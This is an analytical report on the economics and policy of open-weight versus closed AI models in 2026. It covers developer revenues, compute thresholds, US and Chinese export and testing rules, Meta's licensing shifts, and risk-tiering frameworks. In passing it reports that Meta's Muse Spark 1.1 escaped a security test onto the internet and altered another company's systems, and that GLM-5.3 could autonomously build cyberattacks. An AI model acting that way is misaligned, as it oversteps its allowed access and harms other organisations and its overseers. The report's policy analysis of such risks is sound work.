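| ByteDance | 4 | | |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | | |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 50 | |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 to 1 | 163 | 45% |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | | 18% |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models and leave out much of their other AI business.

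Publishing weights explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, and the rest goes to other companies that host them. But DeepSeek seems to earn a high margin on the sales it keeps, an estimated 70% to 80% on access to its V4 models. An efficient developer can apparently still make money when many other companies host its models.

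Open weights can't explain the weak results of consumer apps, because few people would host a chatbot themselves to avoid a subscription. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in 2025, roughly the same share as ChatGPT's, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. Z.ai charges 79 yuan (about $12) for its chatbot, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes revenue from text models inside China as weak and foreign customers as the main source of growth.

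In 2025, Z.ai earned 74% of its revenue by installing customised models for governments, state companies and banks. This work had a margin of about 49%, but each customer needed its own installation and maintenance. Z.ai cut this work to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and moved towards selling access online. Its annualised sales rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Publishing its models' weights evidently didn't prevent this growth, and the publicity may have helped.

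### What bond investors expected

Björkegren's study of market beliefs looks at the economic effects of open models more indirectly, through yields on US government and corporate bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return on buying it at today's price. In theory, people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, so they want fewer bonds and yields rise. Yields should also rise if people expect a catastrophe, since they have little reason to save for a future they won't see.

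The study covers 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, from late 2022 to August 2025. Björkegren tracked long-term Treasury yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero. Andrews and Farboodi, who studied almost entirely closed models, had earlier found a large cumulative fall.

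One possible explanation is that investors expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. Another is that they expected more companies to borrow money to build their own systems. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the pattern may have nothing to do with AI. The study fits 47 windows of 31 days into roughly 700 trading days, so a typical day falls in two of them. Björkegren's statistical model accounts for this overlap, but it still assumes that developers' release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bond prices, such as inflation figures.

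The difference between open and closed releases was the most robust result in Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. Bond yields are also weak evidence of which companies will profit. Share prices would be better evidence, and shares in American AI companies may have done worse around open releases, but those results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

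### Who pays for the next frontier model

If investors expect open models to wipe out a closed developer's margin within months, they have less reason to pay for the next frontier model. ITPro reports a similar argument from Juniper Research, which sees an "existential risk" to the billions borrowed to fund new data centres if customers choose cheap Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* says the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

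So far, 2026 has gone against this prediction. While open models were taking over OpenRouter's traffic, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. On OpenRouter, customers' total spending rose 8.4-fold between January and late November even though the average price per token fell by 84%, because they used 52 times as many tokens. Since early October, however, spending there has not kept pace with use.

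Revenue might have grown even faster without open competition, and companies agreed to much of this year's spending before they knew how good open models would become. The prediction could still come true if open models catch up on the work customers pay most for.

A short lead can also make a company invest more. A closed developer earns a high margin only while it is ahead, so if it stopped training new models, it would lose most of its profit within months. This keeps the existing leaders spending but discourages newcomers, who would have to spread the same training costs over few customers. Open weights could therefore make ordinary AI cheaper while leaving fewer companies at the frontier.

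The funding problem is worse for developers of open models, because other companies can host their models and undercut them from the first day. For now, investors cover the shortfall. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, because the state will probably fund chips before AI developers. But share prices can fall quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the launch of Kimi K3 sent one listed Chinese competitor's shares down 40% in two days.

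### Does the concentration move to chips and cloud services?

Open weights have not prevented revenue from becoming concentrated, since two American companies earn about ten times as much as the six leading Chinese firms. But open weights have made it easy for customers to switch suppliers. Alderson switched a coding tool from Claude to GLM-5.2 by changing a web address and an access key, whereas leaving a supplier like Microsoft can take years of planning. A large market share gives a company less power over prices if its customers can leave in an afternoon, at least for work that an open model does well.

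The money that customers save on models may still go to a few companies that own the chips. Hosting looks competitive so far, as the number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. But the largest models are harder to host. Just loading Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take at least 20 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Open models are so common in China that its market gives an early view of their effects. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* says Chinese developers make their money from cloud platforms, project contracts and selling computing power. ByteDance's cloud division handled 49.5% of the tokens that language models processed on China's public clouds in 2025. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew by 45% in the second quarter of 2026, to $7.1 billion, and its chief executive credited open models with increasing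 demand. Both companies had big cloud businesses before they published any weights, so openness may have strengthened their position without creating it.

Nvidia is expanding Nemotron, its own family of open models, but open weights could weaken its lead among chipmakers because companies that host the models can switch to cheaper chips. Alderson cites one company's claim that running GLM-5.2 costs 2.75 times as much per token on Nvidia's chips as on AMD's.

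Developers are also seeking a share of the revenue that cloud companies earn from their models. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, and Amazon has reportedly agreed to share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai. Moonshot's licence gives Moonshot some leverage over large hosts but exempts companies that use the model internally, and Moonshot would struggle to trace every commercial use. It is also unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in weights, because an automated process produces them and US law usually requires a human author. If courts decide that nobody owns it, large hosts will have much less reason to pay.

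## How governments treat weights, chips and training compute

A government can try to control the chips developers use, the largest training runs or the finished weights. Limits on chips and special rules for large training runs make sense only if compute is a good guide to what a model can do, and limits on weights only if people who can't download a model would struggle to build one as good. The table shows what the main rules of 2026 assume.

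| Rule | What it controls | What it assumes | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Sales of advanced chips and, since November, remote use of them | Methods can't replace missing chips | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute is a fair guide to danger | Lighter duties, but only for models without "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute is a fair guide to danger | Same duties as closed models |
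| US testing framework | Closed US models with leading hacking skills | Tests are a better guide than compute | Reportedly exempt |
| China's proposed export controls | Transfer of 23 AI technologies abroad | Weights and methods are worth guarding | Developers register before release abroad |

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. How long this delays Chinese developers depends partly on how quickly methods improve. Halving a developer's compute, for example, would set it back six months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, but only about three if it grows twelvefold.

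Chinese companies could also rent chips located in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this practice. It restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said China had exploited such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In July, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) had argued that export controls were failing and that the government should abandon them.

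The rule may help show who is right. If rented chips explain much of the Chinese developers' recent progress, their lag should grow over the next year or two. If it doesn't, either better methods are making up for the lost computing power or the developers are still getting access to the chips.

### Thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, secure it against attack, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they don't comply.

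The Act partly exempts open-source developers whose models don't pose systemic risk. They can skip the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if some commercial users need a separate licence. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement. GLM-5.3 should qualify, because it has an MIT licence.

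GLM-5.3 also shows how a dangerous model could stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training its predecessor GLM-5, which has about as many active parameters, took roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If GLM-5.3's base model took the same amount and post-training added less than 45%, the total is under the threshold. Yet Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it may not learn about them until people have downloaded the weights.

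California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

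### How a threshold ages

A threshold in FLOP stays the same while methods improve. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, which is close to the best-known estimate for language models. Two years from now, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only:

10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If training methods became ten times as efficient each year, then after one year a developer could use about a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's rules to build a model as capable as one trained at that threshold today.

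Defenders of a fixed compute threshold usually reply that it still catches the leaders because they keep using more compute. That is a good reply if the purpose is to watch whoever is ahead, but not if it is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. The next table shows how the threshold would have to change for each purpose if the leaders' training runs grow 2.5-fold a year. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed that DeepSeek achieved.

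| Years from now | Threshold that catches the same ability (FLOP) | Cost of a run that size | Threshold that catches only the leaders (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $16 million | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.4 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $600,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, the threshold that covers only the leading models is 56 times the threshold that covers every model as capable as the original 10²⁵ FLOP model. If a regulator keeps lowering its threshold to track that capability, it will soon be supervising universities. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP will cover the leaders and a growing number of followers, but will miss newer, more efficient models that can do what the original could.

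The reply also assumes that the leaders need ever larger runs. Anthropic's chief architect said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that figure includes post-training, California's rules for frontier models don't apply to those models. Anthropic itself is still covered if even one of its models is above 10²⁶ FLOP.

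### American policy up to June 2026

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

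Biden's administration issued an export rule in January 2025 that covered chips and the weights of some closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights, which left most open-source development outside the controls. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts that President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same month. His administration dropped the export rule in May.

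Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the 2024 advice and actively encouraged open weights. It argued that they help startups and researchers and could become global standards, but left the decision to publish to each developer. (A year later, the White House's national security technology strategy did not mention open weights at all, according to Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.)

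On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on early government access to new models. Officials were to write a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using this section of the order to create mandatory licensing. Several developers had already agreed to such access in May, according to EY.

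A test of ability doesn't go out of date the way a FLOP threshold does, because it covers any model that reaches the set level, however little compute was used to train it. But developers can't run a classified test on their own models, so they have to ask the government whether the rules apply.

It was also unclear how voluntary this was. The directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding who could use new frontier models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that companies still made those decisions.

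### The proposed ban on Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in July revived proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios, reports that officials had considered measures including security warnings, limits on government purchases, and an order making American hosts liable if a Chinese model was compromised. Officials reportedly preferred such gradual pressure to a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

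Another option was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The US Entity List mainly restricts what companies may export to a listed firm, not what people may download from it. ChinaTechNews therefore overstates the effect when it describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a developer's technology. Z.ai is already on the list under its older name, Zhipu, and Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

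Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the US government had listed nobody over distillation by October 15, and describes procurement bans and support for American open models instead. On October 21, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, Xinhua reported. Sanctions that restrict dealings with a company don't remove its published weights from the internet.

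In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The committees consider models harder to deal with because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. Their recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are in use.

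The committees also cite a case in South Korea that is more concrete than most. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions there, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, so the attacker may not have needed the published weights.

In early December, American companies could still download and host Chinese open-weight models. The administration had already tightened chip controls, and in September it had announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

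### Whether to exempt open weights from testing

On August 4, officials briefed leading AI companies on the testing framework required by the June order. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go to the government before release. The Chinese news site Guancha cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. Xinhua added that an open model might still face a review later if it made a leap in ability. These details come from unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

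Supporters of an exemption worry about losing users to China. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models whatever Washington does, so shutting down American models would push them towards Chinese ones. That is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against a 30-day test. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued for flexibility, saying that any regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed.

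The exemption also makes little difference as long as American open models are well behind closed ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in early December, trailed the leading closed models by 177 days, so a rule for state-of-the-art models might not have covered it. The United States can't make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it in Beijing, but American testers can download the weights afterwards, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

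The case against the exemption is that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse it from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

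Since nobody can recall published weights, there is in fact a reason to test the new model more carefully before release.

A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. The better answer is to test what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. His reply isn't very convincing, since a closed developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or ban the customer.

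Open developers are exempt, but the secrecy still creates a problem for them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left them out of the August preview. They therefore have little way of knowing what kind of leap would bring their next model under review.

### China's policy on open release

China's government encourages open releases but hasn't promised to keep allowing them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also demanded security and control, and thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance these with openness.

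*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes meetings between China's commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, though the limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a system in which developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, but would submit more advanced technology to a security review and keep the most sensitive models unpublished or inside China.

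On October 16 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not selling foreigners access to it online, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is allowing the releases while making clear that it could stop them. The releases continued, with Moonshot publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

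China's proposal is almost the reverse of American practice. It would supervise model weights but not online access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the June directive against Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of a model on American servers as an export. The United States did not, however, restrict published weights. China's approach makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the technology, because a download, unlike online access, is permanent.

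### What a national rule can reach

The US government could order Hugging Face to delete K3's weights and Amazon to stop hosting the model, but it couldn't delete a copy on a server in Jakarta or on someone's personal drive.

MacCarthy thinks pressure on American platforms would still make a banned model hard enough to get. He compares the objection that only criminals would have it to the same objection to gun control, which many countries have introduced successfully by banning guns. But seizing nine out of ten guns removes most of the danger, whereas anyone with one remaining copy of a model can make more for everyone who wants it.

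MacCarthy's case is stronger for the largest models, because most criminals would have to rent the chips to run one. A government could require cloud companies to check for banned models. This is similar to Khawam's argument that export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. The checks would miss models hosted in other countries and small models that run on a single machine, and altered copies would be hard to recognise.

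The best time to act is before a model's weights are published, when only the developer and its own government can reliably do so. For K3, that government is China's.

### What international testing would require

The United States and China would first have to agree on which models to test and what counts as failing. America's hacking test is classified, so China could hardly accept it as a common standard. A new test would have to detect dangerous skills without revealing to either side how the other breaks into computers.

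Testers would also need to fine-tune an unreleased model to find out what criminals could do with it. This normally requires the weights, which few companies would send to a rival government. Testers could instead work on the developer's machines under supervision. They could then record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file, so that anyone could check that the published weights were the ones tested. The hash wouldn't identify altered copies, because any change to the weights would produce a different hash.

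If a model failed, its developer's government would have to stop the release. China could use its new registration process to do that. Other countries with capable developers would also need to join, or a company could release its model from wherever the rules were weakest. The system would probably not cover models that an army trains and never releases.

MacCarthy would require any model, open or closed, to pass US safety tests before it could be sold in America, and thinks the exemption gives up this leverage over China. The threat of losing American sales would matter to developers such as Z.ai that want to sell online access to foreigners, but it would matter less for weights they already give away.

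MacCarthy is hopeful about narrow, technical cooperation because the two countries already work together against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse images. Hacking is a harder subject, since both governments do it. Biological weapons may be an easier place to start, because neither government could be confident of keeping a pandemic out of its country.

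## Why developers and users combine approaches

Governments have mostly let developers decide which weights to publish, and few large developers make the same choice for every model. Their customers also mix open and closed models, as half of the software developers in Mozilla's survey do.

### Open and closed models from one company

Google and OpenAI give away small models and keep their strongest ones closed. In April 2026 Google published Gemma 4, with up to 31 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026). Google kept its stronger Gemini models closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, after a delay that it attributed to safety concerns, and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later.

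A small open model takes few sales from its developer's flagship, because a customer who needs Gemini's abilities, for example, can't get them from Gemma. The small model does take sales from competitors' cheap models, and programmers who start with it may later pay for the flagship. Özcan and colleagues list higher demand for a developer's other products among the likely motives for openness.

Alibaba publishes much larger models but has often held back the biggest. In September 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, only through its own service, while anyone could download the smaller Qwen3 models. Constellation Research cites a count of 151,448 models on Hugging Face that people have built from Qwen, with roughly 200 more every day. Everyone who builds on Qwen is a possible customer for Alibaba's cloud. But by July 2026 Alibaba was promising to publish a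 2.4-trillion-parameter model, probably because a closed model is harder to sell when Moonshot gives away a larger one.

Other Chinese companies started with closed models and later released open ones. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but more than 100 models and other files in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention an open release could bring, according to Hugging Face (2026).

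Anthropic publishes no weights, but it varies who can use its closed models. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gave vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview while everyone else had to wait. This let Anthropic put to use a model it considered too dangerous to sell widely, and let the partners fix their software before attackers had a similarly capable model.

Some developers publish everything, but only after a delay. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27, so for eleven days nobody could undercut its price for the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing security, but the delay had the same commercial benefit.

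Nvidia has the least to lose from openness because its competitors in AI models also buy its chips. When it published Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, it released training data as well as weights. Most developers would hesitate to release training data because it would help competitors train a rival model.

### Meta's path from Llama to Muse Spark and back

Meta has tried nearly all of these arrangements. After its first Llama model leaked in 2023, the company published its main language models for two years. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, the chief executive argued at the time that publishing any one model would not give away "a massive advantage" because competition was so intense. He also expected openness to be safer, since institutions with a lot of computing power could keep in check bad actors who had less.

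Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as its models approached superintelligence. Meta then spent billions of dollars rebuilding its AI division, and on April 8, 2026 the new team launched its first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy.

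At first, Meta used Muse Spark in its own apps and offered only a private preview to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model even more proprietary than those Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) suspected a competitive motive, because publishing a model reveals its new designs to rivals trying to catch up.

Four months later, on August 10, Meta changed course again and published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model and its first open model in more than a year. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, considered a step up from the old Llama licences. Meta trained the model on data from the closed Muse Spark and compressed each weight to four bits, so it takes up less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's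 *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta's strategy now looked much like Google's.

Meta went further on October 15, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's flagship from the summer, although Meta gave the open version extra safety training. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) was accurate for only about seven weeks, until Amazon's Ergo overtook the model.

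Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to reassure investors and to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If both explanations are right, competition pushed Meta to hide its new designs in April and to give models away in August. Meta can afford either because it earns its money from advertising.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's essay accompanying Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg wrote that maintaining "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that publishing a model gives away little, unless Meta delays publication. Muse Spark Open came out 66 days after Meta announced it would open the model. Nothing shows that Meta chose this delay deliberately, but it would keep most of the advantage Zuckerberg describes.

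The changes matter to anyone who builds on Meta's models. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* warned in August that a supplier that had changed its licensing policy twice in six months was a risk for companies planning years ahead, and pointed out that Zuckerberg had promised only "some" open models. The October release's new licence lets "many developers" use the model free of charge, a narrower permission than Apache 2.0 gives. Chen (2026) mentions the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

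Meta is almost certainly the "major US lab" that Mozilla said had returned to open weights over the summer. Mozilla didn't name the lab, but placed the return in the six weeks after Mozilla's first draft. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* dates the first edition to July 14 and the data in the second to September 1. Meta's Muse Glimmer came out between those dates, whereas OpenAI had returned to open weights a year earlier.

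### Sending easy work to a cheap model

A company can combine open and closed models by routing, which means choosing a model for each job. A simple router follows rules, such as sending translations to an open model and legal analysis to a closed one. A more elaborate router uses a small model to estimate how hard each request is. The company can also send every request to a cheap model first, check the results, and send only the failures to an expensive one. This works well for programming, where automatic tests can do this checking.

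In August 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5 and $3.96 from DeepSeek V4-Pro at busy times. Suppose a company has 100,000 jobs a month that each need 10,000 output tokens, for a total of a billion tokens, and V4-Pro can handle 80% of the jobs.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 does everything | $50,000 |
| V4-Pro does 80%, Fable 5 does 20% | $13,168 |
| V4-Pro tries everything, Fable 5 redoes the 20% that fail | $13,960 |
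| V4-Pro does everything, including the jobs it does badly | $3,960 |

Routing saves about 74%. Trying the cheap model first costs only $792 more than a perfect router would, so the company doesn't need to predict difficulty if it can recognise a bad answer. (The example ignores the cost of input and assumes that both models write equally long answers. If V4-Pro needed twice as many tokens, the second row would be $16,336.)

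Unnoticed mistakes can easily cancel the saving. Each job moved to V4-Pro saves 46 cents. If the open model makes one more unnoticed mistake per hundred jobs than Fable 5, routing saves money only when such mistakes cost less than $46 on average. A wrong clause in a contract can cost far more than that, although a badly worded product description costs far less.

The saving also depends on how cheap the open model is. The investor Tunguz calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less, though DeepSeek has since raised its price. Moving 80% of the spending to a model that is 15% cheaper saves 12%, which may not cover the engineers' time.

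Some companies instead choose between open and closed models by how confidential the data is. A clinic could keep patient records on its own machines and use a closed service for everything else. Meta says two Apple Mac Studios can together hold Muse Spark Open, but this setup is slow because the machines have to read all 42 billion active parameters from memory to produce each token. If each parameter takes one byte and the machines work in turn, that takes 35 milliseconds at Apple's memory speed of 1.2 terabytes a second, so 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 29 minutes. That would be acceptable for an overnight job, but too slow for a doctor with a patient in the room. Closed services also usually come with the security certificates and health-privacy terms that a clinic would otherwise have to arrange itself.

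### Splitting a budget between chips and research

Developers face a similar choice when they divide their money between a bigger training run and research on better methods. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so neglecting either one limits it.

Suppose a developer has $100 million for its next model and can use published methods for free. If it spends R million dollars on research, including chips for experiments, its methods become √(1 + R/4) times as efficient as the published ones. The formula is invented, but it has diminishing returns. Doubling efficiency costs $12 million, tripling it costs $32 million and quadrupling it costs $60 million. The last column shows how many millions of dollars of training with the published methods would give the same result.

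| Research ($ million) | Training ($ million) | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 12 | 88 | 2 | 176 |
| 32 | 68 | 3 | 204 |
| 60 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |

A developer that spends about a third of its budget on research gets twice the effective compute it would get by spending the whole budget on training. If it spent everything on research, it would develop excellent methods but have nothing left to train a model.

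Splitting a budget between research and training is not always best, even though their effects multiply. A developer that does no research still has an efficiency of one, rather than zero, because published methods are free. Research is worthwhile only if it raises efficiency by a larger percentage than it shrinks the training run. Under this formula, a developer with $8 million or less should do no research and use published methods. One with $1 billion should spend about a third of it on research, and would end up with 30 times the effective compute of the developer with $100 million, because it would have both a larger training run and better methods.

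A developer can reuse a good method in its next five models, although the example assumes that each method helps with only one. Reuse makes research more valuable and may be one reason OpenAI appears to spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Leaks make research less valuable, because a method that competitors copy within months gives its inventor a much shorter advantage.

It also assumes that methods work equally well at every scale. Suppose a new method triples efficiency in a $68 million run but only doubles it in a $6.8 million run. The large developer gets the equivalent of $204 million of training, and the small one gets $13.6 million. The large developer has ten times the budget but 15 times the effective compute, even if the small developer invented the method. Methods that work better at larger scales therefore favor companies with both ideas and chips, and give researchers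 with promising ideas a reason to join one.

Zuckerberg adds a third use for computing power, which is serving the people who use the models. He imagines an AI system that improves itself until it gets 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. Its owner would then need just 1% of the world's computing power to have more effective compute than everyone else combined. He argues that any company that refuses to let AI work on its own improvement would fall behind, so Meta should devote enough compute to self-improvement to stay competitive and commit the "significant majority" to users.

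He doesn't say how much is enough. He also writes that companies copy innovations within months, which would make such dominance brief unless the owner kept the method secret or used the lead to move further ahead. Still, his argument shows why even a company that wants to sell AI to billions of people would reserve some of its chips for research.

### Opening models according to tests

Developers currently choose their own mix of open and closed access, often for commercial reasons. Özcan and colleagues would tie openness to demonstrated safety instead. Most models would remain free to download. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some models might never be safe enough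 for any of these forms of access.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, worked out a more detailed version for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if people modify the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
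- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope. The developer should judge the model by what a skilled, well-funded team could make it do after removing the safeguards. Open models therefore reach the yellow and red zones at a lower level of ability than closed ones. An unchanged model could also move from yellow to green if defenders had fixed enough software in the meantime.

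This is more sensible than a single rule for all weights, and it handles ageing better than a compute threshold does. But there is no formula for combining the four considerations, and the developer makes the overall judgment about its own product. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3's delayed release as an example of good practice, and three of the framework's eight contributors work for the model's developer, Z.ai. Meta has tried to reduce this conflict of interest by letting independent directors approve its safety criteria and review each release, but they still sit on the board of a company that Zuckerberg controls.

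The yellow zone's restrictions can also fail if users are allowed to download the model's weights, as happened when the first Llama leaked. A sandbox or a vetted service is safer because the developer keeps the weights.

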